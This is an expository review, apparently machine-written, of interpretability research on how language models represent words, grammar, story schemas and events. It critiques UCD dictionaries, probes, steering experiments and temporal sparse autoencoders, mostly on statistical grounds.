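| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.96 | B |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 0.80 | B |
| (3, 0) | 1 | 0.60 | A |

The loss is −(0.96 + 0.80 + 1)/3 = −0.92. The first vector goes to B because only direction counts, even though it is much closer to A in ordinary distance (0.63 versus 4.05).

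Training can now improve B. Scaled to length 1, the two vectors assigned to it are (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), which add up to (0.8, 1.6). If B also has length 1, the sum of its cosines with the two vectors equals its dot product with (0.8, 1.6), which is largest when B points in the same direction as (0.8, 1.6). Turning B in that direction gives both vectors a cosine of 0.89 with it and lowers the loss to −0.93.

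Spherical k-means assigns each vector to the dictionary entry nearest in angle, moves each entry to the average direction of its group, and repeats. UCD has the same objective, and Wu and colleagues describe it as finding clusters. An entry that isn't the nearest to any vector doesn't affect the loss, so ordinary training by small corrections would not move it. The number of entries is therefore an upper limit on the number of patterns found.

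### One label per token

Unlike the chunks defined earlier, a UCD entry uses all the neurons and has no radius, so every vector gets a label, even one that resembles nothing in the dictionary.

Each vector also gets only one label, so a vector that fits both an entry for "cheese" and one for nouns in general would get only one of the two. With overlapping balls or SAE features, it could get both.

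UCD ignores the order of the activation vectors, so shuffling them before training would not change the loss. The method can find types of moment, such as "at an adjective", but not chunks that span several tokens. Wu and colleagues leave the unsupervised discovery of multi-token chunks to future work. The merging stage of discrete sequence chunking could be a starting point, because it needs only a sequence of labels, which UCD can supply for a network with thousands of neurons.

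### Two thousand entries for *Emma*

Wu and colleagues ran LLaMA-3-8B on sentences from Jane Austen's novel *Emma*, one sentence at a time. They trained a separate dictionary for each layer, with 2,000 entries of 4,096 numbers each. UCD reduces the activity of all 32 layers on a 100-token paragraph to 3,200 labels.

They plotted these labels for the opening of the novel. In early layers, commas had similar labels to one another, and so did adjectives, but in later layers the labels diverged. The commas are weak evidence because a comma is the same token each time. Adjectives are more informative because a shared entry for different words can't be a record of one word's identity. But the adjectives Austen uses to introduce her heroine, "handsome, clever, and rich", also all praise a person and appear in a single list. Separating grammar from meaning and position would require adjectives from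 unrelated sentences.

The researchers also drew the most frequently used entry in layer 10 as an image, next to two activation vectors assigned to it and one assigned to another entry. The entry looks more like the first two, which the method guarantees because it assigns vectors to entries by similarity.

### How good a match is 0.5?

The cosine between an activation vector in layer 10 and its best-matching entry was typically around 0.5. The squared cosine is the share of the vector's squared length that lies along the entry, so the entry that labels a typical token accounts for about a quarter of the squared length of that token's activation vector.

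A match of 0.5 is still far better than chance. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/64 away from zero, so the best match among 2,000 random entries would be only about 0.05.

Activation vectors are not random directions, however, and may all share a common component. If a quarter of every vector's squared length lay along the same direction, a dictionary with a single entry in that direction would reach a cosine of 0.5 at every token without distinguishing any of them. Training a one-entry dictionary would show how much of the observed 0.5 is due to such a component. One could also subtract the average vector from the data before training, so that the entries can describe only differences between tokens.

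The later paper gives the same figure of around 0.5, but also describes a peak near 1 for predictable tokens. Both can be true if most tokens match moderately and a few match almost perfectly. For example, if a tenth of the tokens had a cosine of 1 and the rest 0.45, the average would be about 0.5.

The experiment's design could by itself produce some perfect matches. The model processed each sentence separately, so it had no earlier context at the first word. Every sentence that begins with "She" therefore gives exactly the same vector at that word, in every layer. A dictionary with 2,000 entries has room for a few such repeated openings. Leaving out the first word or two of each sentence would show whether these openings account for the peak.

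### Matching entries with parts of speech

To interpret the entries, Wu and colleagues labeled the first 5,000 words by part of speech with an automatic tagger. The labels came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of text whose tags are finer than the categories taught in school. For example, singular and plural nouns have separate tags, as do several verb forms. The researchers correlated every entry with every tag, then plotted the highest correlation for each tag in each layer.

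They report very strong correlations for some tags, and say that other tags, such as possessive nouns, have entries "purely responsible" for them. The correlations peak in earlier layers and persist in later ones. They think this agrees with earlier research on where networks process grammar, and conclude that entries learned without labels are candidates for the parts of a network that handle abstract concepts.

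A correlation between an entry and a tag depends on how often each of them occurs. If we record both as 0 or 1 for every word, the correlation is

r = (N·b − n·t) / √(n·t·(N − n)·(N − t))

where N is the number of words, n the number assigned to the entry, t the number with the tag, and b the number with both. The table applies this formula to four invented cases, all with 5,000 words.

| Tag | Words with the tag | Words in the entry | Words with both | Correlation |
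|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possessive ending | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1.00 |
| Determiner | 400 | 200, all of them "the" | 200 | 0.69 |
| Singular noun | 500 | 25 | 25 | 0.21 |
| A rare tag | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.29 |

The noun entry contains only nouns, but it has the lowest correlation because it covers just 25 of the 500 nouns. If UCD divided the nouns among 20 such entries, it would separate them perfectly from other words, but the plot would still show a weak link to grammar. A low maximum correlation is therefore poor evidence that the network does not group words by a tag.

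Dictionary size also affects this. The later paper compares sizes from 500 to 8,000 entries. A larger dictionary can always fit the vectors at least as well as a smaller one, because it can keep all the smaller one's entries and add more. But it will also tend to split a common part of speech into smaller groups, which lowers each group's correlation with the tag. A dictionary of 8,000 entries would have more entries than the first paper's experiment had tagged words. In that paper, Wu and colleagues suggest looking for a version of the method that does not need a fixed number of entries.

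A fairer measure would use all the entries together. One could give each entry the most common tag among its words in one half of the text, then use those tags to predict the tags of the words in the other half. Twenty entries for nouns would then count as a success. The tags must be tested on a separate half because an entry that contains only one word always agrees perfectly with that word's tag.

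Comparing entries with tags can also miss meaningful units. An entry for family relationships, with words such as "father", "sister" and "aunt", would correlate only weakly with the tag for singular nouns. People could identify such units by looking at the words in each entry and naming what they share. They should also see random groups of words, without being told which groups are random, because people can find a common theme in almost any small group.

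### The best of two thousand correlations

The plotted values are maxima over 2,000 entries, so some would be high even if the entries had nothing to do with grammar. The dictionary has one entry for every 2.5 tagged words on average. The tag in the last row of the table occurs four times in the text. Each of these four words must belong to some entry. If that entry has three words, its correlation with the tag is at least 0.29, even if the other two words don't have the tag. If it has one word, the correlation is 0.50.

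Chance raises the maximum correlation much less for common tags. If a tenth of all words are singular nouns, about one in a thousand random groups of three words will contain only singular nouns. Among 2,000 random groups, we would expect two like this, each with a correlation of only 0.07. A maximum of 0.4 could therefore be well above chance for singular nouns but no better than chance for a rare tag.

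Shuffling the tags would provide the right baseline for each case. The researcher keeps the entries fixed, randomly reassigns the tags among the 5,000 words, and looks for the best correlation as before. Repeating this a thousand times shows how high the best correlation tends to be by chance. A real tag's best correlation should clearly exceed those found when that tag is shuffled.

Fresh text would also remove the chance inflation in the correlations that comes from choosing the best of 2,000 entries for each tag. One could choose the entry using the first 2,500 words and calculate its correlation on the next 2,500. A text by another author would be a harder test, because the names and favourite expressions of *Emma* would no longer help.

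### Grammar or particular words

The simplest alternative explanation is that the entries represent individual words, and neither shuffling nor fresh text would rule it out. For example, the Penn Treebank has no tag for possessive nouns. It gives the noun in "Emma's" its usual tag and the ending *'s* a separate one, so the correlation with possessive nouns is probably a correlation with the ending. Because the ending's tag has hardly any forms besides *'s*, an entry that responds only to that token would match the tag almost perfectly in any text, without representing possession. The tag for "to" is an even clearer case, because it applies to no other word.

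The same problem affects tags with more word forms, but less strongly. In the table above, an entry for the word "the" has a correlation of 0.69 with determiners. We can calculate a baseline for word identity alone by treating each word form as a separate entry and finding the best correlation for each tag. The correlations for UCD's entries would have to exceed this baseline to be evidence that the entries group different words by grammar.

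Layer 0 would offer a similar comparison, because a dictionary trained there can use word identity and similarities between the words' stored vectors, but not context. Wu and colleagues leave this layer out of their plots of correlations, so the peak in earlier layers is hard to interpret. The model may have computed the parts of speech by that depth, or the vectors there may still be close to their inputs, as the results for "cheese" suggested.

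A variant of the shuffling test would give each word the same invented tag everywhere it occurs. Every "the" might become an adverb and every "happy" a preposition. An entry that recognises only one word could match these invented tags as well as it matches real ones, but an entry that groups words by grammar could not. The test can't distinguish the two kinds of entry for the possessive ending and "to", because each of those tags covers only one word form.

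Words that can be more than one part of speech are a better test. In *Emma*, "her" is a possessive pronoun in "her father" and a personal pronoun in "asked her". If the possessive "her" shared an entry with "his" and the personal "her" shared one with "him", word identity could not explain the grouping. However, LLaMA-3 processes text from left to right, so its vector at "her" is the same in "She saw her" and "She saw her father". A tagger can tell the two apart by looking at the next word, so even a network that represented grammar perfectly would not match all the tags. A fair test would use cases where the earlier words determine the part of speech, as in "a walk" and "to walk".

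An automatic tagger will make mistakes in a novel from 1815, and each mistake would weaken a real grammatical entry's correlation with its tag. The tagger also labels words, whereas LLaMA-3 processes tokens, so a word with several tokens needs a rule for which of its vectors receives the tag.

### Phrase structure in five numbers

Grammar also joins words into phrases, which UCD cannot represent. In *Blackbird Language Matrices*, Merlo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied phrases by compressing whole sentences. They use "chunk" in a linguistic sense, for parts of a sentence such as "the computers" or "with the program". Their work uses puzzles, modelled on intelligence tests, in which a solver sees seven sentences that follow a hidden pattern and has to choose the eighth.

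In one experiment, the researchers took single sentences from the puzzles. The sentences about agreement have a subject, up to two prepositional phrases and a verb, as in "The computers with the program of the experiment are broken." Each noun can be singular or plural, and the verb agrees with the subject. This gives two patterns without a prepositional phrase, four with one and eight with two, or 14 in total. The researchers used 286 sentences of each pattern.

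To represent a sentence, they averaged its token vectors from Electra, a language model that reads in both directions. The result is a list of 768 numbers. They then trained a small network to compress this list to five numbers and expand those to 768 again. For each input sentence, the network saw one other sentence with the same pattern and seven with different patterns. Apart from a term that keeps the five numbers within a standard range, the loss was

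max(0, 1 − s₊ + s₋)

where s₊ is the score (the product of two vectors) between the network's output and the sentence with the same pattern, and s₋ is its average score with the other seven. If s₊ is 4 and s₋ is 3.5, the loss is 0.5. It reaches zero when s₊ leads by at least 1.

The training relied on labels, because the researchers used the patterns to choose the sentences. In this respect the compressed vectors resemble a probe more than a UCD dictionary. Their advantage over a simple probe is that a researcher can change one of the five numbers and see how the output changes.

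In the test, the network had to pick the sentence with the same pattern from eight options, so guessing would succeed one time in eight. Merlo and colleagues report F1 scores between 0.896 and 0.975 across ten data sets. The F1 score here is the share of correct choices, because the network chooses exactly one option each time.

| Agreement sentences | F1 |
|---|---|
| English | 0.959 |
| French | 0.951 |
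| Italian | 0.917 |
| Romanian | 0.896 |

French and Italian mark the plural in words like "the" as well as in nouns, while English and Romanian rely on endings. But English and Romanian have the highest and lowest scores, so this difference does not explain the ranking.

Individual words could again explain part of the success. "Is" or "are" shows whether the subject is singular or plural, and the number of prepositions shows the number of prepositional phrases. Harder cases are pairs such as "with the programs of the experiment" and "with the program of the experiments", which differ only in which noun is plural. The French results include such patterns, and the researchers report high accuracy on all 14. But the training and test sentences come from the same pool, so they probably share many nouns. If "program" usually appears in the first phrase and "experiment" in the second, knowing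 which noun is plural is enough to identify the pattern. Repeating the test with averages of the tokens' stored input vectors would measure how much Electra's processing adds, and keeping some nouns only for the test would show whether the network recognises the positions.

The researchers then set each of the five numbers in the compressed vectors, one at a time, to ten different values within its usual range, and let the network expand the result. For French, changing the first number made the network confuse patterns that differed only in whether the second prepositional phrase was singular or plural. Changing the second or third did the same for whether the subject and verb were singular or plural. In English sentences with verbs such as "break", the first number affected the distinction between active and passive, and the fifth affected that between a phrase naming the agent ("by the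 student") and other prepositional phrases. Not all the numbers had an identifiable role.

For grammatical number, these changes blurred the difference between singular and plural but did not reliably turn one into the other, as a graft is meant to do. The researchers also made the changes in the small network they had trained, so Electra itself never processed an altered vector. The experiment therefore shows that the averaged vectors contain information about grammatical number that can be separated from other properties, but not that Electra uses it in this form.

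Merlo and colleagues also used the compressed sentences to solve the full puzzles. A second stage received five numbers for each of the seven sentences and produced a vector for the missing one. At the level of single sentences, this training was closer to label-free, because the network had to match each sentence with itself rather than with the other six, without pattern labels. The two-stage system made far fewer grammatical errors on the agreement puzzles than a simpler network that received all 768 numbers per sentence. Most of its remaining mistakes were grammatical sentences that broke the sequence, for example by using a singular noun where the pattern required a plural. The simpler network's input contained all the information in the compressed vectors and more, so the improvement must come from making the phrase structure easier to use.

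## Story structure at the ends of sentences

The most abstract unit Wu and colleagues claim to have found represents a *schema*, a typical order of events shared by many stories. Two stories can follow the same schema without sharing a distinctive word or a grammatical pattern, so a unit for a schema would be much more abstract than a unit for "cheese" or for adjectives.

### Four steps with food

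Wu and colleagues used a story schema with four steps: the narrator goes to a place that sells food, buys something, eats it and reacts. They took 20 stories that follow these steps and 13 that do not, and applied population averaging (PA) to the activation vectors at the tokens that end sentences. This gave them a chunk for the schema, which they tested on 18 new matching stories and 15 new non-matching ones.

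The conference slides by Wu and colleagues include two matching stories and two non-matching ones. One matching story begins "I went to the coffee shop, ordered a latte, sat down, took a sip", and one non-matching story begins "I microwaved leftovers, ate on the couch, and scrolled through my phone". Wu and colleagues report that the chunk is active at sentence ends in the matching stories but not in the others. They conclude that PA captures schemas "beyond surface-level concepts or syntax".

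This test is better than the one with "cheese" in one respect. A full stop is the same token in both kinds of story, so any success after layer 0 must come from information about the preceding words. That information could be a summary of the plot or something much cruder, such as the fact that the sentence mentioned a café.

### What 18 test stories can establish

Wu and colleagues plot the detection results but don't give the numbers in the text. With 18 matching stories, each miss lowers the true positive rate by 5.6 percentage points, and even a perfect score leaves considerable uncertainty. A detector that catches a share r of all such stories will catch 18 in a row with probability r¹⁸, which is 2.5% when r is about 0.81. The 95% confidence interval for 18 hits out of 18 therefore extends down to about 81%. The table gives this interval and those for three other possible results.

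| Possible result | Observed rate | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 18 matching stories caught | 100% | 81% to 100% |
| 16 of 18 matching stories caught | 89% | 65% to 99% |
| 14 of 18 matching stories caught | 78% | 52% to 94% |
| 0 of 15 other stories flagged | 0% | 0% to 22% |

For these intervals, each story counts as one independent case, so testing several sentence ends from the same story, or the same stories in every layer, does not make the sample larger.

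As with single words, PA should occasionally miss a new case. If each of the 20 training stories supplied one vector, it should miss about one new story in 21, so a single miss among the 18 test stories would not count against the schema.

### Eating out, contentment or an order of events

The non-matching stories on the slides don't follow the matching stories' order of events, but they also lack a shop and a purchase. In the second, the narrator bites into a burrito from home and then walks into the office. So a detector of eating out, or of words like "bought" and "ordered", would also classify all four printed stories correctly.

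A detector of contentment would do the same. The opening sentences of the two matching stories end with a smile and with love for the latte, just before the token where PA takes its vector. The opening sentences of the non-matching stories end with a greeting and a phone.

New test stories could separate these explanations. The table shows which of four invented stories each kind of detector should flag.

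| Story | Eating out | Contentment at the end | Order of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| I went to the café, bought a tea, took a sip and spat it out. | yes | no | yes |
| At the café I sipped my friend's tea, liked it and then bought one. | yes | no | no |
| I went to the library, borrowed a novel, read a page and loved it. | no | yes | yes |
| My sister made soup at her flat, and I loved it. | no | yes | no |

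The second story has the same kinds of events as the schema, but in a different order. The third follows the schema's order in a different setting, if we define the steps more generally as going somewhere, getting something, using it and reacting.

A chunk learned only from food stories would include neurons that represent food, so it would probably fail to match the library story even if the model represents the general order. To look for that order, a researcher would have to vary the setting during training, so that the neurons for food vary too and drop out of the chunk.

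Another useful story would tell the events backwards: "I smiled after eating the muffin I had bought at the bakery." The events still happen in the schema's order, but the sentence mentions them in reverse. It should therefore activate a unit for the order of events but not one for the order of the words.

Using the existing stories, a researcher could train a simple classifier on word counts alone. If the classifier separated the 18 stories from the 15 as well as PA does, the result could be explained without a schema.

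### How people divide experience into events

In 1973, the psychologist Newtson asked people to watch a film and divide it into meaningful units, and they largely agreed on the boundaries. *Predictive Event Segmentation and Representation with Neural Networks* (Basgol, Ayhan and Ugur, 2022) describes this experiment and the *event segmentation theory* of Zacks and colleagues, now the dominant theory of how people divide experience into events. According to the theory, people hold a model of the current event in working memory and use it to predict what comes next. When their predictions suddenly get worse, they switch to another model and perceive a boundary.

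For example, while someone is serving coffee, an observer can predict that the guest will reach for the cup. Once the guest has taken it, a model of serving coffee no longer helps predict what happens next. *Multiple event segmentation mechanisms in the human brain*, which gives this example, leaves open which signal triggers the switch to a new model. Güler, Serin and Günseli (2025), in *Prediction error is out of context*, argue that context stability matters more than failed predictions.

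Events also contain smaller events. *The Metastable Mind* (Gozukara, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of preparing breakfast, which includes brewing coffee, which in turn includes boiling water. The review also reports that brain activity patterns stay stable for a while and then change quickly, and that these stable periods last longer in regions that handle more abstract information.

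Event segmentation theory is about cutting experience into parts. A schema, also called a script, is knowledge about which parts usually follow one another. The food story experiment tests only for schemas, because the researchers chose the sentence ends in advance and PA just sorted them.

### Restaurants, airports and invented weddings

In 2018, Baldassano, Hasson and Norman looked for scripts in brain activity by comparing patterns across stories, much as PA does. *Schema representations in distinct brain networks support narrative memory during encoding*, a follow-up, describes the 16 stories they used, each about three minutes long. Eight were about eating at a restaurant and eight about catching a flight, and every story had four stages. In the restaurant stories, the characters enter, sit with menus, order and wait, and then eat. In the airport stories, they enter, go through security,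 wait at the gate and board.

Half of the stories were clips from films such as *Pulp Fiction* and *Mr. Bean*. For the other half, an actor read aloud from film and television screenplays. In several brain regions, the 2018 study found that patterns for the stages of a script recurred across stories and across the two formats. Shared images or sounds could not explain this, because a film clip and a spoken story have almost none in common. The patterns in one region, the medial prefrontal cortex, were weaker in a separate group that received the same events in scrambled order. But the two scripts still differ in content, such as menus in one and boarding gates in the other.

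In *Neural codes track prior events in a narrative and predict subsequent memory*, Collin, Kempner and colleagues (2025) removed this difference in content. They showed 40 people animated weddings from an imaginary island. Couples from the North and the South performed the same rituals equally often, but in different sequences.

| Couple from | First ritual | Second ritual | Third ritual |
|---|---|---|---|
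| North | campfire | coin | egg |
| North | flower | torch | painting |
| South | campfire | torch | egg |
| South | flower | coin | painting |

An egg follows the coin in the North and a painting follows it in the South, so a viewer who sees only the coin cannot know which to expect. The letters CD posed the same kind of problem for the 12-neuron network.

The participants learned the sequences from 24 weddings on the first day and watched 12 new weddings in a scanner on the second. Their brain activity distinguished North from South, individual sequences from each other, and past rituals from current ones. The rituals cannot explain the difference between North and South because both had the same rituals. The label might explain it, since each video mentioned at the start where the couple came from, and participants had to remember this. The stronger the pattern for North or South was during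 a wedding, the better participants later remembered its details.

A language model could read the same weddings as text. The sentence about the coin could then be identical in both cultures, and any difference in the model's activations at its full stop would have to come from earlier sentences. To ensure that the difference didn't just reflect the word "North", a researcher could omit the label and let the earlier rituals identify the sequence.

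### Asking a model where events end

In *Large language models can segment narrative events similarly to humans* (2023), Michelmann, Norman and colleagues tested whether GPT-3, a model now several generations old, could place event boundaries. They defined an event in the prompt as "an ongoing coherent situation" and told the model to copy a story word for word, starting a new line whenever one event ended and another began.

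People had listened to the same three stories and pressed a key at each boundary. The researchers treated the moments when many people pressed it at about the same time as the consensus. They then assigned every boundary to the nearest sentence end and calculated the share of sentence ends on which the model and the consensus disagreed. In a second version of the prompt, they asked for *long* events.

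| Story | Boundaries in the consensus | Events found by GPT-3 | Disagreement | Long events found by GPT-3 | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pieman", first hearing | 19 | 23 | 25.5% | 14 | 22.3% |
| "Pieman", second hearing | 20 | 23 | 24.5% | 14 | 19.1% |
| "Monkey in the Middle" | 43 | 88 | 25.0% | 59 | 19.3% |
| "Tunnel Under the World" | 30 | 139 | 26.4% | 76 | 16.8% |

The published figures for "Pieman" fit a total of 94 sentence ends, so GPT-3 and the first consensus differed on 24. If GPT-3 marked 23 sentence ends as boundaries and the consensus marked 19, they must have shared nine. Boundaries placed at random would match at between four and five sentence ends on average.

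Michelmann and colleagues also found that GPT-3 was closer to the consensus than the average participant on the first hearing of "Pieman" (26.1% disagreement over repeated runs, against 28.1%). But this measure favours segmentations with few boundaries. A segmentation with no boundaries would disagree only at the 19 consensus boundaries, or 20% of sentence ends, and so would do better than both GPT-3 and the average participant. Some participants marked far too many boundaries by this standard. The participant who marked the most chose 86, which means a disagreement of at least 71%. GPT-3 may therefore have done better than the average participant partly because it marked a moderate number of boundaries.

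The comparison with chance is more reliable because it keeps the number of boundaries fixed. The researchers shuffled the sentences 100,000 times and recalculated the disagreement each time. With the original prompt, GPT-3 did better than chance on all three stories, though only narrowly on "Monkey in the Middle" (p = 0.044). Two repeat runs on that story, with slightly different boundaries, gave p-values of about 0.07.

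They also recorded the probability of a new line at each point in the model's output. It correlated with the share of people who pressed the key, at 0.31 to 0.37 for "Pieman" but only about 0.1 for "Monkey in the Middle". GPT-3 had an advantage over the listeners because its prompt included the text after each boundary, though the listeners could hear pauses and intonation.

This experiment shows what information about events a model can give when prompted. Its activations must have contained enough information to place the new lines, but we can't tell from the output which layer held that information or in what form. The experiment also doesn't show that the model tracks event boundaries when it reads a story without being asked about them. A researcher might also find boundaries in a model's activations that are missing from its answers. The experiment with the food stories has the opposite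 limitation, since it examines activations without testing whether the model can describe what usually happens in a café.

### Predicting events before the model writes them

More recently, *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used activations at sentence ends to predict how a story would continue. Four openly available models, with 24 to 32 billion parameters each, wrote 500 stories each from the prompt "Write a long story". Another language model marked 23,355 main events in these stories and labelled each with one or more of three kinds of change: within a character, between characters (such as a quarrel between friends), or in the outside world (such as a burning house).

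Three people checked the events in 30 stories without knowing which passages the model had chosen. A majority accepted as main events 91.9% of the model's events, 28.6% of passages with minor actions, and 4.9% of passages that were plain description. The distinction between main and minor events is therefore not sharp.

The researchers saved each model's activation vectors at the ends of sentences as it wrote. They used linear probes on the vectors from the end of each event to predict the labels of the next event, the one after that, and so on. They trained the probes on 300 stories from each model, chose the settings on another 100, and tested on the remaining 100.

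The score is *average precision*, which is computed by ranking all positions by how strongly the probe predicts a label, then averaging the precision at each true case. For example, if the first and third of three ranked positions are true cases, the precision is 1 at the first and 2/3 at the third, so the score is 0.83. The natural baseline is the share of true cases, which is what a probe would score if it gave every position the same value.

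The researchers also compared the probes with text-only predictors, which received a numerical summary of the story so far, produced by a separate Google model. The table gives the scores for the next event, averaged over the three labels.

| Model that wrote the stories | Activations | Better of the two main text predictors | Share of true cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.701 | 0.611 | 0.472 |
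| Qwen | 0.643 | 0.602 | 0.430 |
| Gemma | 0.754 | 0.673 | 0.473 |
| Mistral | 0.656 | 0.575 | 0.466 |

The activations predicted event types better than the baseline for at least four events ahead in every model, but they significantly outperformed both text predictors only for the next event. After two friends quarrel, for example, a reader can tell from the text that their relationship will probably change again soon. Predicting event types several events ahead is therefore weak evidence that the model has planned the story.

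The advantage for the next event is more interesting because, on average, 344 characters separate one event from the next, so the probes were doing more than guessing the next word. But as Jung and colleagues point out, a stronger text predictor might do as well. One test would be to have a second language model read the same unfinished story and train probes on its activations. If those probes predicted the next event just as well, the information would be available to any capable reader and need not reflect the plans of the model writing the story.

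The experiment with the food stories also lacks this comparison. The study of lookahead, in turn, doesn't test for schemas, because its three labels describe kinds of change rather than a fixed order of events.

### Steering a story towards social events

Jung and colleagues then tried to influence the stories. They took a probe's direction for predicting social events and added it to OLMo's activation vectors in one layer at every step of writing. Subtracting it should make social events rarer. As a control, they added a random direction of the same size. They generated 100 stories per condition at six strengths, where strength 1 is the typical spread of the activation vectors along the probe's direction.

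The effect was clear in both directions only at the two highest strengths. The figures are percentage-point changes in the average share of social events, compared with unaltered stories.

| Strength | Direction added | Direction subtracted | Random direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | +17.1 | −24.4 | −6.6 |
| 32 | +26.1 | −32.7 | −7.8 |

The number of social events changed too. At strength 16, stories averaged 4.6 social events with the direction added and 1.4 with it subtracted, compared with 3.6 in unaltered stories. At strength 32, adding the direction left seven of the 100 stories without any events.

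The intervention affected more than social events. Adding the direction at strength 16 also reduced the share of events with changes in the outside world by 9.8 points and the share with changes within characters by 7.0 points. An event can have several labels, so an increase in one label does not automatically reduce the others.

The researchers altered OLMo's activations at every step of the writing, which may have made it more likely to write about relationships throughout the story rather than changed a plan for the next event. A stricter test would alter the activation vector at the end of just one sentence and check whether only the next event changed.

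Gemma's activations gave the best predictions of all four models, but steering Gemma failed. In a pilot with 30 stories per condition, adding and subtracting the direction both reduced the share of social events at strength 8, and most of the stories degenerated. At strength 16, all the stories degenerated and none contained a recognisable event. A direction that predicts what a model will write therefore cannot always control what it writes.

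## Units that last for a passage or a conversation turn

In the experiments on stories, researchers examined activity only at the ends of sentences. But the topic of a passage and the speaker in a conversation stay the same for dozens or hundreds of tokens, so a unit that represents either should be active for just as long. The features of an ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few dictionary entries, are often active for only a single token. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2025) lists more than 50 features of one public SAE that respond to the word "the".

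They and three other groups have changed SAE training to get longer-lasting features. Their methods come from sparse coding, a neuroscience theory in which a few entries from a large dictionary describe each input, rather than from models of chunking. None of the methods builds a long unit by joining short ones, as discrete sequence chunking does, so a feature for biology does not contain features for the words of a biology text.

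### Continuity that ordinary training ignores

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, trace the problem to what SAE training minimises:

Σ ( ‖x_t − D z_t‖² + c R(z_t) )

Here x_t is the activation vector at position t, D the dictionary, z_t the list of feature strengths, R a penalty for using many features, and c the weight of that penalty. The sum has one term for each position and none that links two positions. In Bayesian terms, minimising this sum means finding the most probable feature strengths, with the penalty acting as the prior (what one expects before seeing the data). Under this prior, the features at one position give no information about those at the next. The prior also implies that about as many features are active at the end of a text as at the beginning.

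An SAE often computes similar features for similar vectors, so the prior does not rule out continuity. But training does not reward continuity, and a tight limit on the number of active features can break it. Lubana and colleagues prove that if the number of directions in which activation vectors can vary equals or exceeds this limit, some vectors very close together get different sets of features.

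They then measured how activation vectors change over a text in two language models. The *intrinsic dimension* at a position, roughly the number of independent ways its vectors differ between texts, increased steadily with position but stayed nearly constant in artificial data without such a trend. A weighted sum of the 500 preceding vectors could also explain up to 80% of the current vector's variance.

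Part of the 80% follows from the number of dimensions alone. Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model that Lubana and colleagues used for most of their later tests, has 2,304 neurons per layer, so 500 random directions would account for about 22% of a random vector. The rest is still large and conflicts with the assumption that positions are independent.

### A predictable part and a new part

Their alternative, *Temporal Feature Analysis*, splits every activation vector in two:

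x_t = D z_p + D z_n

A single attention layer computes the predictable part, D z_p, by comparing the current vector with those from the preceding text and combining the earlier vectors into a prediction. An ordinary SAE then represents what remains, the new part D z_n, with a few features. Suppose a layer has two neurons, all earlier vectors lie along the first neuron's axis, and the current vector is (4, 1). The predictable part is then about (4, 0), and the new part about (0, 1). Only the new part has to be sparse, so the predictable part can use any number of dictionary entries.

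On web text, the two parts together reconstructed Gemma-2-2B's activations as well as the best ordinary SAE, with a normalised error of 0.139 for both. The predictable part supplied 74% to 81% of the reconstruction's length but alone explained only 11% to 17% of the variance, compared with 64% to 66% for the new part. A slowly changing background would produce this combination. If a neuron has the values 10, 11, 9 and 10, a constant prediction of 10 supplies nearly all of the length but explains none of the variance. Some of this background may be common to all text and unrelated to the topic.

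To test whether the predictable part follows events, Lubana and colleagues had GPT-5 write 50 stories with clear event boundaries. They subtracted the average code, to remove anything common to all tokens, and measured the cosine similarity between pairs of tokens' codes. In the predictable part, tokens from the same event were much more similar than tokens from different events. Tokens generally had low similarity to each other in the new part and in ordinary SAE features.

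Distance could explain some of this difference. Two random tokens from the same 50-token event are 17 tokens apart on average, while tokens from two neighbouring events of that length are 50 apart. A code that combines earlier vectors will be similar at nearby positions even in a text without events, because nearby positions share most of those vectors. A fair comparison uses pairs the same distance apart, such as two tokens ten positions apart within an event and two tokens ten positions apart across a boundary.

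The predictable part also separated speakers. Lubana and colleagues trained their method on the version of Gemma-2-2B without chat training, then applied it to the first 350 tokens of 1,000 conversations with the chat version. On a two-dimensional map of the predictable codes, the user's and assistant's tokens formed distinct regions, and a conversation traced a smooth path. The paths for ordinary SAE features were jagged, scoring about 25 to 30 on a measure of winding, compared with 2 for the predictable part.

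Results for sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb, were harder to interpret. Lubana and colleagues compared 50 of these sentences with 50 unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". In the predictable part, the similarity between subject and verb was almost the same in both sets, while in SAE features it varied a great deal. They argue that the predictable part keeps all possible readings open. But the similarity would also be the same in both sets if the predictable part contained nothing about grammar, so this result needs support from a test in which the predictable part has to differ between sets.

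In one experiment, the researchers gave Gemma-2-2B a 500-token random walk over a small network of words such as "apple" and "car", from which the model can learn which words may follow which. They then altered the model's activity by replacing its representation of the last word with that of a different word. When they replaced the predictable part, the model's next-word predictions changed as the network required for four of nine target words, but replacing the other codes produced this change for none of them.

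The split worked less well in a late layer of a Llama model, about 81% of the way through, where the new part described most of the signal. Lubana and colleagues suggest that late layers discard context the model no longer needs to predict the next token. If so, ordinary SAEs might suit those layers better.

### Making neighbouring tokens agree

Bhalla and colleagues keep the ordinary SAE and change only its training. They reserve 20% of the features for *high-level* information such as the topic and leave 80% for *low-level* information such as the form of the current word. Two reconstruction errors divide the work:

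L_H = ‖x − x̂_H‖² and L_L = ‖x − x̂‖²

The reconstruction x̂_H uses only the high-level features, while x̂ uses all of them. The high-level features therefore have to reconstruct the vector as well as they can on their own, and the low-level features add what is missing.

Nothing so far makes the high-level features last. For this, training takes two adjacent tokens from each of N sequences and adds the term

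−log [ exp s(z_i, z′_i) / Σ exp s(z_i, z′_j) ]

where z_i stands for the high-level features at a token of sequence i, z′_i for those at the token before it, and s for cosine similarity. The sum runs over all N sequences j. A second term does the same with the two tokens exchanged. The loss is low when a token resembles its own neighbour more than it resembles tokens from other sequences.

The other sequences are necessary because giving every token in every text the same features would trivially make neighbours match. The table shows the loss for a batch of two sequences.

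| High-level features | Similarity to own neighbour | Similarity to the other sequence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the text | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| Same for all tokens | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Unrelated from token to token | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.69 |

A loss that rewarded only agreement between neighbours would give the best score to the constant features in the second row. When the loss also includes the contrastive term, constant features do no better than random ones.

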